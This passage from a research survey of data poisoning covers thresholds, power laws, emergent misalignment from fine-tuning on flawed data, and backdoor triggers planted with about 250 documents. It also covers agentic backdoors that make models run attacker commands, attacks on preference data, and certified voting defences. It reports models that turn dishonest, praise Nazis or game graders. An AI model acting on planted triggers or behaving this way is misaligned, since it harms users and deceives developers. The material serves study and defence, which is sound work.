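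| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 (52%) | 24.8 |

Accuracy falls before the corrupted share reaches the threshold. ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points by the time the poisoned share reached 2.9%, and only another 4.6 between 2.9% and 50%. This flattening is partly due to the attack's design, which aimed for weights that would lower accuracy by 21.7 points and no more. But a model that has moved only part of the way towards bad weights is already less accurate, so the share needed to reach those weights is a poor guide to when the damage starts.

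The thresholds in the table are also higher than the theory guarantees. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the constant for two classes, 0.278, because it predicted the results better. The proven constant for ten classes is about four times as large, which lowers the guaranteed threshold for ResNet-18 to about 25% of the data. For ResNet-34, with 200 classes, the guaranteed threshold drops to about 9%.

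The attack could use pixel values that no real image contains. With 9.1% of the training data corrupted, clipping the poisoned images to the normal range reduced the loss from 63.8 to 26.8 points for logistic regression and from 20.1 to 12.5 for the convolutional network. Removing training points with outlying gradients then recovered only about one point more.

### A power law in pretraining

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how much worse these predictions get as the corrupted share of the text rises.

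They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on web pages. The smallest model was trained on 8.7 billion tokens, and a model with 774 million weights on 16.5 billion. They inserted poisoned conversations at random places in this text. In each one, the user's message contained a rare character ten times, and the answer was either random bytes or a passage of French translated from an English document. They measured the corrupted share ε in tokens, not documents. For every poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same architecture, number of tokens and schedule, and compared the two on clean text that neither had been trained on.

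Their measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The damage is the relative increase:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1

A power law fitted the results well:

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

The exponent a was generally not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training, and both were higher for larger models at the end of the planned schedule. The exponent started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

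A power law Δ = Cε^a has no breakdown point, because Δ is finite for every corrupted share ε. It also has no share at which the damage suddenly starts to grow faster, since doubling ε multiplies Δ by 2^a whether ε goes from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 10% to 20%. As with a classifier's error rate, any threshold depends on the largest acceptable damage δ, and here the threshold is ε = (δ/C)^(1/a).

The damage per unit of corruption is Cε^(a−1), which falls as ε grows if the exponent a is below 1, so the first corrupted examples do the most harm. With a = 1/2, the first 1% of corruption does as much damage as the next 3%. Removing half of the corrupted data from a training set then reduces the damage by only 29%, compared with 75% when a = 2.

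The law describes two particular kinds of poison rather than the worst possible kind, so it isn't a maximum bias curve. The rare character marks every poisoned conversation, so a model can learn to limit its gibberish to text after that character. Unmarked corruption might do more harm to ordinary text. A poisoned model also trains on fewer clean tokens than its counterpart, because both train on the same total number, and this alone causes some damage, roughly in proportion to ε.

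### Why a smooth problem gives an exponent of 2

Halder and colleagues proved that the simplest theory of training predicts a = 2. Suppose that training minimises the mixture

L(θ) = (1 − ε)·L_clean(θ) + ε·L_poison(θ)

and that both losses are smooth (in the strict sense that a power series describes them near the clean optimum θ₀). At θ₀ the gradient of the clean loss is zero. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss there, with positive curvature in every direction, and let g be the gradient of the poisoned loss. A small ε then moves the minimum to

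θ ≈ θ₀ − ε·H⁻¹g

This shift is proportional to ε, and its rate is the influence function averaged over the poisoned data. The clean loss is flat at its own minimum, however, so a small shift raises it only by an amount proportional to the square of the shift:

Δ ≈ (ε²/2)·g′H⁻¹GH⁻¹g

where G is the curvature of the loss on the clean test data, which must also have its minimum at θ₀.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, with clean loss θ²/2 and poisoned loss (θ − 10)²/2. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, the combined loss is lowest at θ = 10ε. At ε = 1%, the weight is 0.1 and the clean loss rises by 0.005. At 2%, the weight is 0.2 and the clean loss rises by 0.02, four times as much.

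The estimator in this example is the sample mean, whose breakdown point is zero in large samples. It still has a mild exponent of 2 because the poisoned values stay fixed at 10 while their share shrinks. The breakdown point is defined for an adversary who can also change those values, so a favourable exponent for one kind of corruption does not imply robustness to another.

An exponent other than 2 means that some assumption of the proof fails. For example, if training stops before reaching the minimum, the clean loss still has a slope, and the damage includes a term proportional to ε. Smoothness still allows only whole-number powers as ε approaches zero, so a genuine exponent of 0.7 or 1.6 would need a different mechanism.

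### Two exponents in a solvable model

Halder and colleagues found such a mechanism in a regression model they could solve exactly. It has P unknown coefficients and D training examples, and each example carries information about only one coefficient, drawn at random. Clean examples differ in their strength U, and the probability that U exceeds t is t^(−q) for t above 1. When q is small, very strong examples are fairly common.

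The fitting procedure caps the strength of each example at a level τ. A low cap discards information from strong clean examples, while a high cap gives poisoned examples more influence on the fit, because the adversary's outputs grow in proportion to τ. The analyst chooses the τ that minimises the total damage. The result depends on the number of examples per coefficient.

If the ratio P/D stays fixed while ε shrinks, then for some constants K and K′

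Δ ≈ K·τ^(−q) + K′·ε·τ², with a smallest value of order ε^(q/(q+2))

If there are far more examples than coefficients, then for some constants A and B

Δ ≈ (A·τ^(1−q) + B·ε·τ)², with a smallest value of order ε^(2−2/q)

For q = 2, the exponent is 1/2 with few examples per coefficient and 1 with many. Ignoring constants, corrupting 1% of the data (ε = 1%) causes damage of 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The table also covers other corrupted shares and the smooth case.

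| Corrupted share | Few examples per coefficient (ε^(1/2)) | Many examples per coefficient (ε) | Smooth problem (ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

The two regimes differ in how the poison spreads over the coefficients. When τ = 10 and ε = 1%, with about one example per coefficient, roughly 1% of the coefficients receive a poisoned example and have too little clean data to outweigh it. Each of these is wrong by about 10, so the average squared error over all coefficients is 0.01 × 10² = 1. With thousands of examples per coefficient, 1% of each coefficient's examples are poisoned, so every coefficient is wrong by about 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.01.

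In simulations, the measured exponents followed both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. The exponent is below 1 for every q when there are few examples per coefficient, but with many it approaches the smooth value of 2 as strong examples become rarer. With many examples and q = 2, the exponent is 1, which matches the filter for high-dimensional means, whose error of order σ√ε corresponds to a squared error proportional to ε.

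The same dataset can show both exponents. If each coefficient has 1,000 examples, the poison reaches every coefficient at ε = 1% but only about one in ten at ε = 0.01%. The exponent changes when ε is near P/D, which is 0.1% here. Halder and colleagues therefore warn that a law fitted at moderate shares may not hold at very small ones.

They suggest that training time plays the role of the cap in language models. Training fits the directions in which the loss curves steeply before it fits the flat ones, so stopping early limits what the model learns in flat directions from both clean and poisoned data. If the remaining clean error falls as T^(−β) with training time T, and the influence of the poison grows as T^γ, balancing the two gives a = 2β/(β + γ), which lies between 1 and 2 if β is greater than γ. Measurements on a model with 168 million weights showed many very flat directions.

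The explanation is still a hypothesis. It requires training to stop near a particular time that depends on ε, and Halder and colleagues assume that their runs did. But when they compare models at the same T, their formula reduces to a term proportional to ε plus a term proportional to ε². Over a limited range, such a sum can look like a power law. For example, 0.1ε + 5ε² grows about fortyfold between 1% and 10%, as does ε^1.6. A fitted exponent between 1 and 2 is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism. If both terms are positive, the sum can't produce an exponent below 1, so the exponent's decline below 1 in the smaller models remains harder to explain.

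### Fine-tuning on narrow bad data

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how it behaves as an assistant. Developers shape that behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws made it misbehave on inputs unrelated to that code, an effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

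Several groups have since mixed bad examples with good ones to find out how many bad ones it takes to change a model's behavior. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used sets of 6,000 examples in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed flawed code with ordinary helpful chat. They asked their test questions with and without an instruction to fill in a code-like template. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) examines honesty after fine-tuning on everyday instructions mixed with some wrong medical advice.

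| Source | Model | Bad data | Good data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Misaligned from 25% bad data |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Secure code | Mildly misaligned at 75% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, plain questions | GPT-4o / GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Chat | Below 0.4% / 2.1% of answers misaligned, up to 90% bad data |
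| Dubiński and colleagues, code template | GPT-4o / GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Chat | 22.3% / 31.2% of answers at 20% bad data, 25.0% / 43.3% at 90% |
| *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong medical advice | Everyday instructions | Noticeably less honest at 2% |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports more dishonesty in all four models fine-tuned on data with misaligned samples.

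The critical share thus ranges from 2% to more than 90%, and much of the difference comes from which test is used. Wang and colleagues measured a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call the "toxic persona" feature, which also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The feature was clearly more active at 5% bad data, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

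The effect of bad data also depends on the good data mixed with it. Flawed code and chat are easy to tell apart, so a model can learn to misbehave only in contexts that look like code. That would explain why even 90% bad data had little effect on plain questions in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. Secure and insecure code are written in response to the same kinds of request, so the model has fewer cues for keeping the two behaviours separate.

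Broad misalignment also seems to depend on the share of bad data, not just the count. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, only on bad career advice. The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on all 5,900 examples, and slightly more often after training on a random 5% of them (295 examples). Fifty-nine examples were too few to have this effect. Wang and colleagues' mixture with 5% bad data also contained about 300 bad examples, but it included 5,700 good ones, and the misalignment score stayed at zero. The models, topics and graders differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that good examples counteract bad ones.

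The choice of bad examples can matter as much as their number. Paulo and colleagues ranked their examples by an approximation to the influence function and trained on different selections of 5%. One selection led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another to only 20%. A curve based on typical bad examples therefore understates the damage an adversary could do by choosing the examples.

Averaged over questions, misalignment looks more like a gradual increase than a sudden jump as the share of bad data grows. With the code template, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose quickly up to 20% bad data and then very little up to 90%. Misalignment was already present at 5%. Results on individual questions were less regular. On some, misaligned answers appeared abruptly above a certain share, and on others they peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. To check this, Dubiński and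 colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and trough did not overlap.

A smooth change inside a model can also look like a sudden jump in its outputs. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −10 and rise by 2 with every 10 percentage points of bad data. The rate of misaligned answers is then 0.005% with no bad data, 0.25% at 20%, 12% at 40% and 50% at 50%. A test with a few hundred answers would probably find nothing at 20% and a serious problem at 40%. This hypothetical example shows why a score of zero at some share of bad data doesn't establish a threshold.

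Misaligned answers can become less common as the share of bad training data rises. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, some of which showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that invited this. Under the same prompt, 15.7% of the model's answers were misaligned when 20% of the examples were bad, but only 6.7% when all of them were. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate hardly changed. An estimator's maximum bias can't fall in this way, because an adversary with more corrupted points can always leave some of them harmless. Experiments with one fixed kind of bad data have no such guarantee, so a test at 100% bad data does not necessarily show the worst case.

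The order of the data also affects a trained model, unlike an estimator that treats all points alike. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on secure code. Fewer than 150 secure examples almost eliminated the misaligned answers, although about 98% of the fine-tuning data across both stages was insecure. Dubiński and colleagues found that such a repair can be superficial. After further training on good chat data, their models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues, even after 10,000 good examples.

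## Hidden triggers: why the number of examples can matter more than the share

Halder and colleagues found that a model's general quality falls along a power law in the corrupted share, so a large volume of clean data protects it. Clean data does not protect against backdoors in the same way. In the main experiment on the subject, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed about the same while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold.

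### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random places and trained three models for each combination, for 72 models in total.

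The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger string. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training. They compared the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text is then visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share, the attack on the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

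Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then trained three versions of Pythia, taken from different stages of its original training, on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. Four batches were enough for a strong backdoor in all three, although the last version had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

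If a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor, the share required tends to zero as the data grow. In that sense the breakdown point is zero, like that of the sample mean. But a model with a backdoor still works on inputs without the trigger. On eight standard benchmarks, a version of Pythia with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of the original.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

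Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. In a similar test, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

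They then searched for formulas that describe these results. For Llama, with m poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they obtained

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The number required is almost constant because it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas could fit the same measurements, so the exact form means little outside the range they tested.

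### The share among examples with the trigger

A simple explanation is that a model learns how to respond to a trigger only from examples that contain it. Suppose that m corrupted examples contain the trigger and give the planted response, while k clean examples contain it and give a normal one. If the model can treat inputs with the trigger separately, all the other data drop out of the problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the planted response. The loss on the relevant examples is

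−m log p − k log(1 − p)

which is lowest at

p = m/(m + k)

A model that always chooses the likelier response switches to the planted one when m exceeds k, that is, when more than half of the examples with the trigger are corrupt. The same limit of one half applies to the median and to the single input in Kearns and Li's proof.

If the trigger never occurs in clean data, k is zero and the corrupted examples are the whole sample. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but they were all of its evidence about the trigger. Adding more clean text of the same kind would not change this, because none of it would contain the trigger.

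Classical theory already covers this case. For the model y = bx, Davies and Gather show that no equivariant method can have a breakdown point above (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the share of observations at x = 0. If x is 1 for examples that contain the trigger and 0 for all others, and the clean data contains no triggers, then Δ is 1 and the bound is zero.

The bound is above zero for triggers that do occur in clean data. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every million clean documents, always with a normal continuation. It appears 1,000 times in a billion documents, so an attacker needs more than 1,000 poisoned documents to outnumber the clean ones. With ten billion documents, the attacker needs more than 10,000. The number required grows with the data, but the share stays at about one in a million. Each behaviour has its own breakdown point, which depends on how often the correct behaviour appears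 in clean data in the same circumstances. The related lethal dose conjecture ties the number of corrupted examples that a prediction can withstand to the amount of clean data needed to learn it.

A developer who knew the trigger could therefore defend the model by adding clean examples that contain it, which raises k. But if the trigger is an arbitrary string, the developer cannot know which examples to add.

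### Why one example is not enough

With k = 0, the formula gives p = 1 for any m above zero, so a single poisoned document should be enough. But 100 were too few, which means something must counteract the poison even when no clean example contradicts it.

One candidate is the tendency of training to leave a model close to where it started. Clarke and colleagues represent this in a small regression model with a penalty on large changes, which has the same effect as c extra clean examples that contain the trigger. When there is plenty of clean data without the trigger, and k clean examples with it, the trigger's coefficient b minimises

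m(1 − b)² + (k + c)b²

so that

b = m/(m + k + c)

Clarke and colleagues set c to 1,500 for illustration. With k = 0, 100 poisoned examples then produce 6% of the planted trait, 500 produce 25% and 5,000 produce 77%. Since c does not depend on the size of the dataset, neither does the number of poisoned examples needed for a given effect.

This gives a constant count greater than one but does not predict its value. Nobody has derived c from the properties of a model, and experiments suggest it depends on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo sixteenfold and kept the dataset size the same, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20.

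The expression m/(m + c) also has the wrong shape. It rises fastest at the start, but in practice the first few poisoned examples have almost no effect. If c is 20, so that 20 examples give a 50% success rate, then 5 examples should already give 20%. Souly and colleagues' formula for Llama gives about 1% with 5 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 11% with 10, 55% with 20 and 78% with 30.

Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. They tested batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned, and found that denser batches required more poisoned examples in total. This fits their hypothesis, because all the examples in a batch are used in a single step. When a few hundred documents are scattered through billions of tokens, two of them rarely share a batch, so the number of poisoned steps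 is almost the same as the number of documents. The hypothesis would explain why 100 documents could fail at every model size, but not why the limit lies between 100 and 250.

### Clean data without the trigger

Clarke and colleagues found a case in which clean examples without the trigger were essential for the trigger to work, although the explanation implies that they make no difference. They told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The copy never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

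Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such unrelated data. In the new experiment, the poison worked only when it was diluted with clean lists. Clarke and colleagues argue that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the data do not show which of them goes with German. In their account, a model trained only on those lists learns to associate the trait with the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

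The same effect appeared in a small classifier for handwritten digits. The poisoned images showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and were labeled 7. With 500 of these in the training data, the network classified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

The attack still needed both the trigger and a minimum number of poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the lists, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait. Adding more clean data weakened the effect again once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. That limit cannot hold in general, because Souly and colleagues' largest model learned its backdoor from only about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

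The two sets of results are compatible if clean data matter mainly because they provide a contrast. Pretraining text consists almost entirely of documents without the trigger. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues also included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example. With that contrast already present, more clean data made little difference.

Training on clean data after the poison can weaken a backdoor. After the German backdoor had reached nearly 100% success in Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples across batches. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. No clean example contained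 the trigger, so m/(m + k) was 1 throughout, but later training still changed weights that the backdoor relied on.

Training that targets the unwanted behaviour removes it faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training with German questions answered in English, examples a developer could write without knowing the trigger. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero.

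### Failures that are already possible

There is also a theoretical result in which the required share tends to zero, although the count does not stay constant. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider a learner that sometimes gets a particular input wrong because its random training set happened to be misleading. Let p be the probability of this without an attack. They proved that an adversary can raise it to at least 1 − γ by replacing no more than

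√( n · ln(1/(pγ)) )

of the n training examples. To raise the probability from 1% to 99%, the adversary needs about 3,000 replacements in a million examples, or 0.3%. In a billion examples it needs about 96,000, or 0.01%.

The square root comes from random variation between training sets. Suppose each of 10,000 training examples has some feature with probability one half, and the learner fails on the chosen input if fewer than 4,884 examples have it. This happens in about 1% of training sets. A typical training set has 5,000 examples with the feature, so changing 117 of them causes a failure. About 99% of training sets need at most about 233 changes, which is within the theorem's limit of 303. The number of examples with the feature varies by chance in proportion to √n, so a failure that sometimes happens by chance can usually be caused by changing only a few multiples of √n examples.

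The theorem has these conditions:

- The training examples are independent of one another.
- The learner is deterministic. For a learner that uses random numbers, the failure must depend only on the training data, or on the distribution of models that the data produce.
- The adversary sees the whole training set before changing it, and knows both the chosen input and the correct labels.
- The failure already has some chance of occurring without an attack.

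The replacements all have correct labels, so checking labels would not reveal the attack. The proof shows that suitable replacements exist but not how to find them efficiently. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later gave polynomial-time methods for such attacks when the initial chance of failure is not negligible.

Whether the required share tends to zero depends on how small that chance, p, is. If p falls as a power of n, the limit is still close to √n. But if p is e^(−0.01n), the limit is about 0.1n replacements, a fixed 10% of the data. The median of a large normal sample is a case like this, because the probability that it lands a full standard deviation from the centre falls exponentially with n. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the median's high breakdown point.

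The theorem does not explain the result with 250 documents either. Without poison, a model has practically no chance of learning to produce gibberish after a particular string, and the theorem's adversary cannot use inputs that never occur in clean data. The attackers in Souly and colleagues' experiment could, so no clean examples competed with their poisoned ones.

### Opinions and actions planted in pretraining

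Many attacks concern subjects that ordinary text already covers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) studied short texts that favour one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight, and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

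The effect depended on the poisoned share. In the smallest model, preference for the promoted company rose by 3.0 percentage points at a share of 0.001% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. But for a model of a given size, a larger share also means more poisoned tokens. Comparing models of different sizes helps separate the two, because a larger model with a tenth of the share may have seen about as many poisoned tokens. The counts below are calculated from the model sizes.

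| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model, a tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.27 million | 65M weights, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709M weights, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
| About 0.55 million | 150M weights, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3B weights, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65M weights, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709M weights, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150M weights, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3B weights, 0.01%: +18.7 |

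The effects in each row are fairly close despite the tenfold difference in share, so even here the count predicts the effect better than the share does. This is surprising if clean text about the companies competes with the poison. Such text grows with the dataset, so m/(m + k) should stay the same at a fixed share. But the effect at 0.001% rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Perhaps clean text seldom compares the companies directly, which would keep k small, or perhaps larger models learn more from each example. Graf and colleagues increased model size and data together, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

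Instruction tuning on clean data removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the effect fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The differences between poisoned shares also narrowed, and in the largest model all three shares left between 2.3 and 3.3 points. An attack that needs only a fixed number of documents to influence a pretrained model may therefore have little effect on the assistant that developers build from it.

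Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relation to size. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choice. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command, which is more lenient than measuring success on a single attempt.

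The following success rates are for the more effective of the two designs, after all later training, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned.

| Trigger | 0.6B weights | 1.7B weights | 4B weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in the user's own request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string inserted into the task | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Poisoning did not reduce general ability. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and a clean one averaged 58.3%.

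These results don't fit well with a universal count of 250. Even at a share of 0.1%, or about 500,000 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only a tenth of the prompts. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run. A run with twenty times as many gave 0.8%, so the figures at this level are mostly noise. The experiment shows that the number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour and on what happens after pretraining. It can't show whether the count or the share determines success, because all the models had the same amount of pretraining data.

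The rare string also did worse than ordinary text, although a string that never occurs in clean data should face the least competition. The comparison is confounded, because one trigger was part of the request and the other appeared in added material that had little to do with the task.

Graf and colleagues' models and Hu and colleagues' models differ in size, planted behaviour and later training, and any of these could explain why size had opposite effects. Instruction tuning may teach a model to give balanced answers to comparisons in general, which would counteract a planted opinion. But the agents' later training taught them to run commands and never contradicted the planted command. Their backdoor became visible only after the first stage of that training, when they learned the format in which agents receive requests.

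An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues simulated public comments on a sample of web pages and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would survive text extraction and filtering. At that rate, getting 250 documents through would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Filters thus multiply the number of attempts needed by a large factor, but this factor does not grow with the size of the training set.

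### Preference data

After instruction tuning, developers often train a model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly.

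The published thresholds for preference data are mostly shares, and they vary widely. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tried to plant a universal backdoor through RLHF. According to Clarke and colleagues, the attack failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. *SAFER* (2025) cites 2024 studies in which poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a backdoor through DPO and flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, found a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the effect.

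In a dataset of fixed size, a poisoning threshold of 5% is also a fixed number of examples, so the threshold could depend on either the share or the number. Researchers can only find out which one matters by varying the amount of clean data separately. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining did not vary it separately and often reported only the share.

Preference data may also be harder to exploit because they influence a model's answers less directly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs used for DPO, but the attack succeeded on only 30% of new prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Both models had learned the poisoned preferences. The share of poisoned training pairs on which they favoured the attacker's answer rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. One explanation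 is that DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another, so the attacker's answer can become more likely than the alternative and still be too unlikely for the model to write it.

Theoretical work suggests the same for one type of attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that an attacker who can only add preference pairs may need many of them to mislead training on a fixed dataset. An attacker who flips existing labels needs no new pairs but is limited to the questions and answers already in the dataset.

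A defence borrowed from trimmed regression is well suited to attacks that flip a fixed number of labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes calculating, before training, which K pairs would do the most damage if their labels were flipped, and removing them. This bounds the error in the gradient for every attack with at most K flips. One part of the bound covers flips that remain after trimming, and the other covers the information lost by removing clean pairs. If the number of flips stays constant as the dataset grows, the defence removes a smaller share of the data. Removing 100 pairs takes away 10% of a dataset of 1,000 but only 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000, although the removed pairs may be among the most informative.

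Some training methods use no preference labels. In group relative policy optimisation, a model writes several answers to each prompt, and a fixed rule scores them, for example by checking the solution to a mathematical problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that an attacker then has no outside labels to corrupt. But this protection depends on where the answers come from. Blagoev and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attack is possible when many untrusted machines generate them.

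## Voting defences and the number of corrupted examples they tolerate

In ordinary training, every corrupted example can influence the single model being trained. A voting defence trains many models on separate parts of the data, so each corrupted example reaches only one of them. It is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof that up to a stated number of corrupted examples cannot change a given prediction.

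### One part, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the following method:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example itself, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train one model on each part. Sort the data and fix the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
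3. Show a new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

An adversary who inserts or removes one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. The other examples stay where they are, because the hash ignores the rest of the data. In the worst case the vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The prediction therefore survives any attack with no more changes than

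(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller.

Suppose 50,000 training examples are split into 1,000 parts of about 50 each, and one model is trained on each part. For some input, 700 models vote for one label, 200 vote for another, and the remaining 100 are split among other labels. Each insertion or removal affects one part, so it can reduce the lead of 500 votes by at most two. The prediction therefore tolerates 250 insertions or removals (249 if ties go to the runner-up), or 0.5% of the data. Replacing an example counts as a removal and an insertion, which may affect two parts, so the guarantee covers only 125 replacements.

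With two labels, coded 0 and 1, the majority vote is the median of the votes. A ruined model therefore does no more harm to the vote than a distant outlier does to a median, and if all the models agree, the adversary has to ruin about half of them to change the result. But corrupting one example may be enough to ruin a model. In that case, with 50 examples per part, the adversary can corrupt half of the parts by changing only 1% of the data. In general, the limit falls from the median's one half to one half divided by the number of examples in a part.

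The proof makes no assumptions about the loss, the network, or whether training finds the minimum. Networks that can fit every point undermine robust losses, but in a voting defence, a network that fits its corrupted points still casts only one vote. The guarantee also holds if the data are already corrupted. If the dataset differs from a clean one by no more than the certified number of changes, training on the clean one would have given the same prediction, though that prediction may be wrong.

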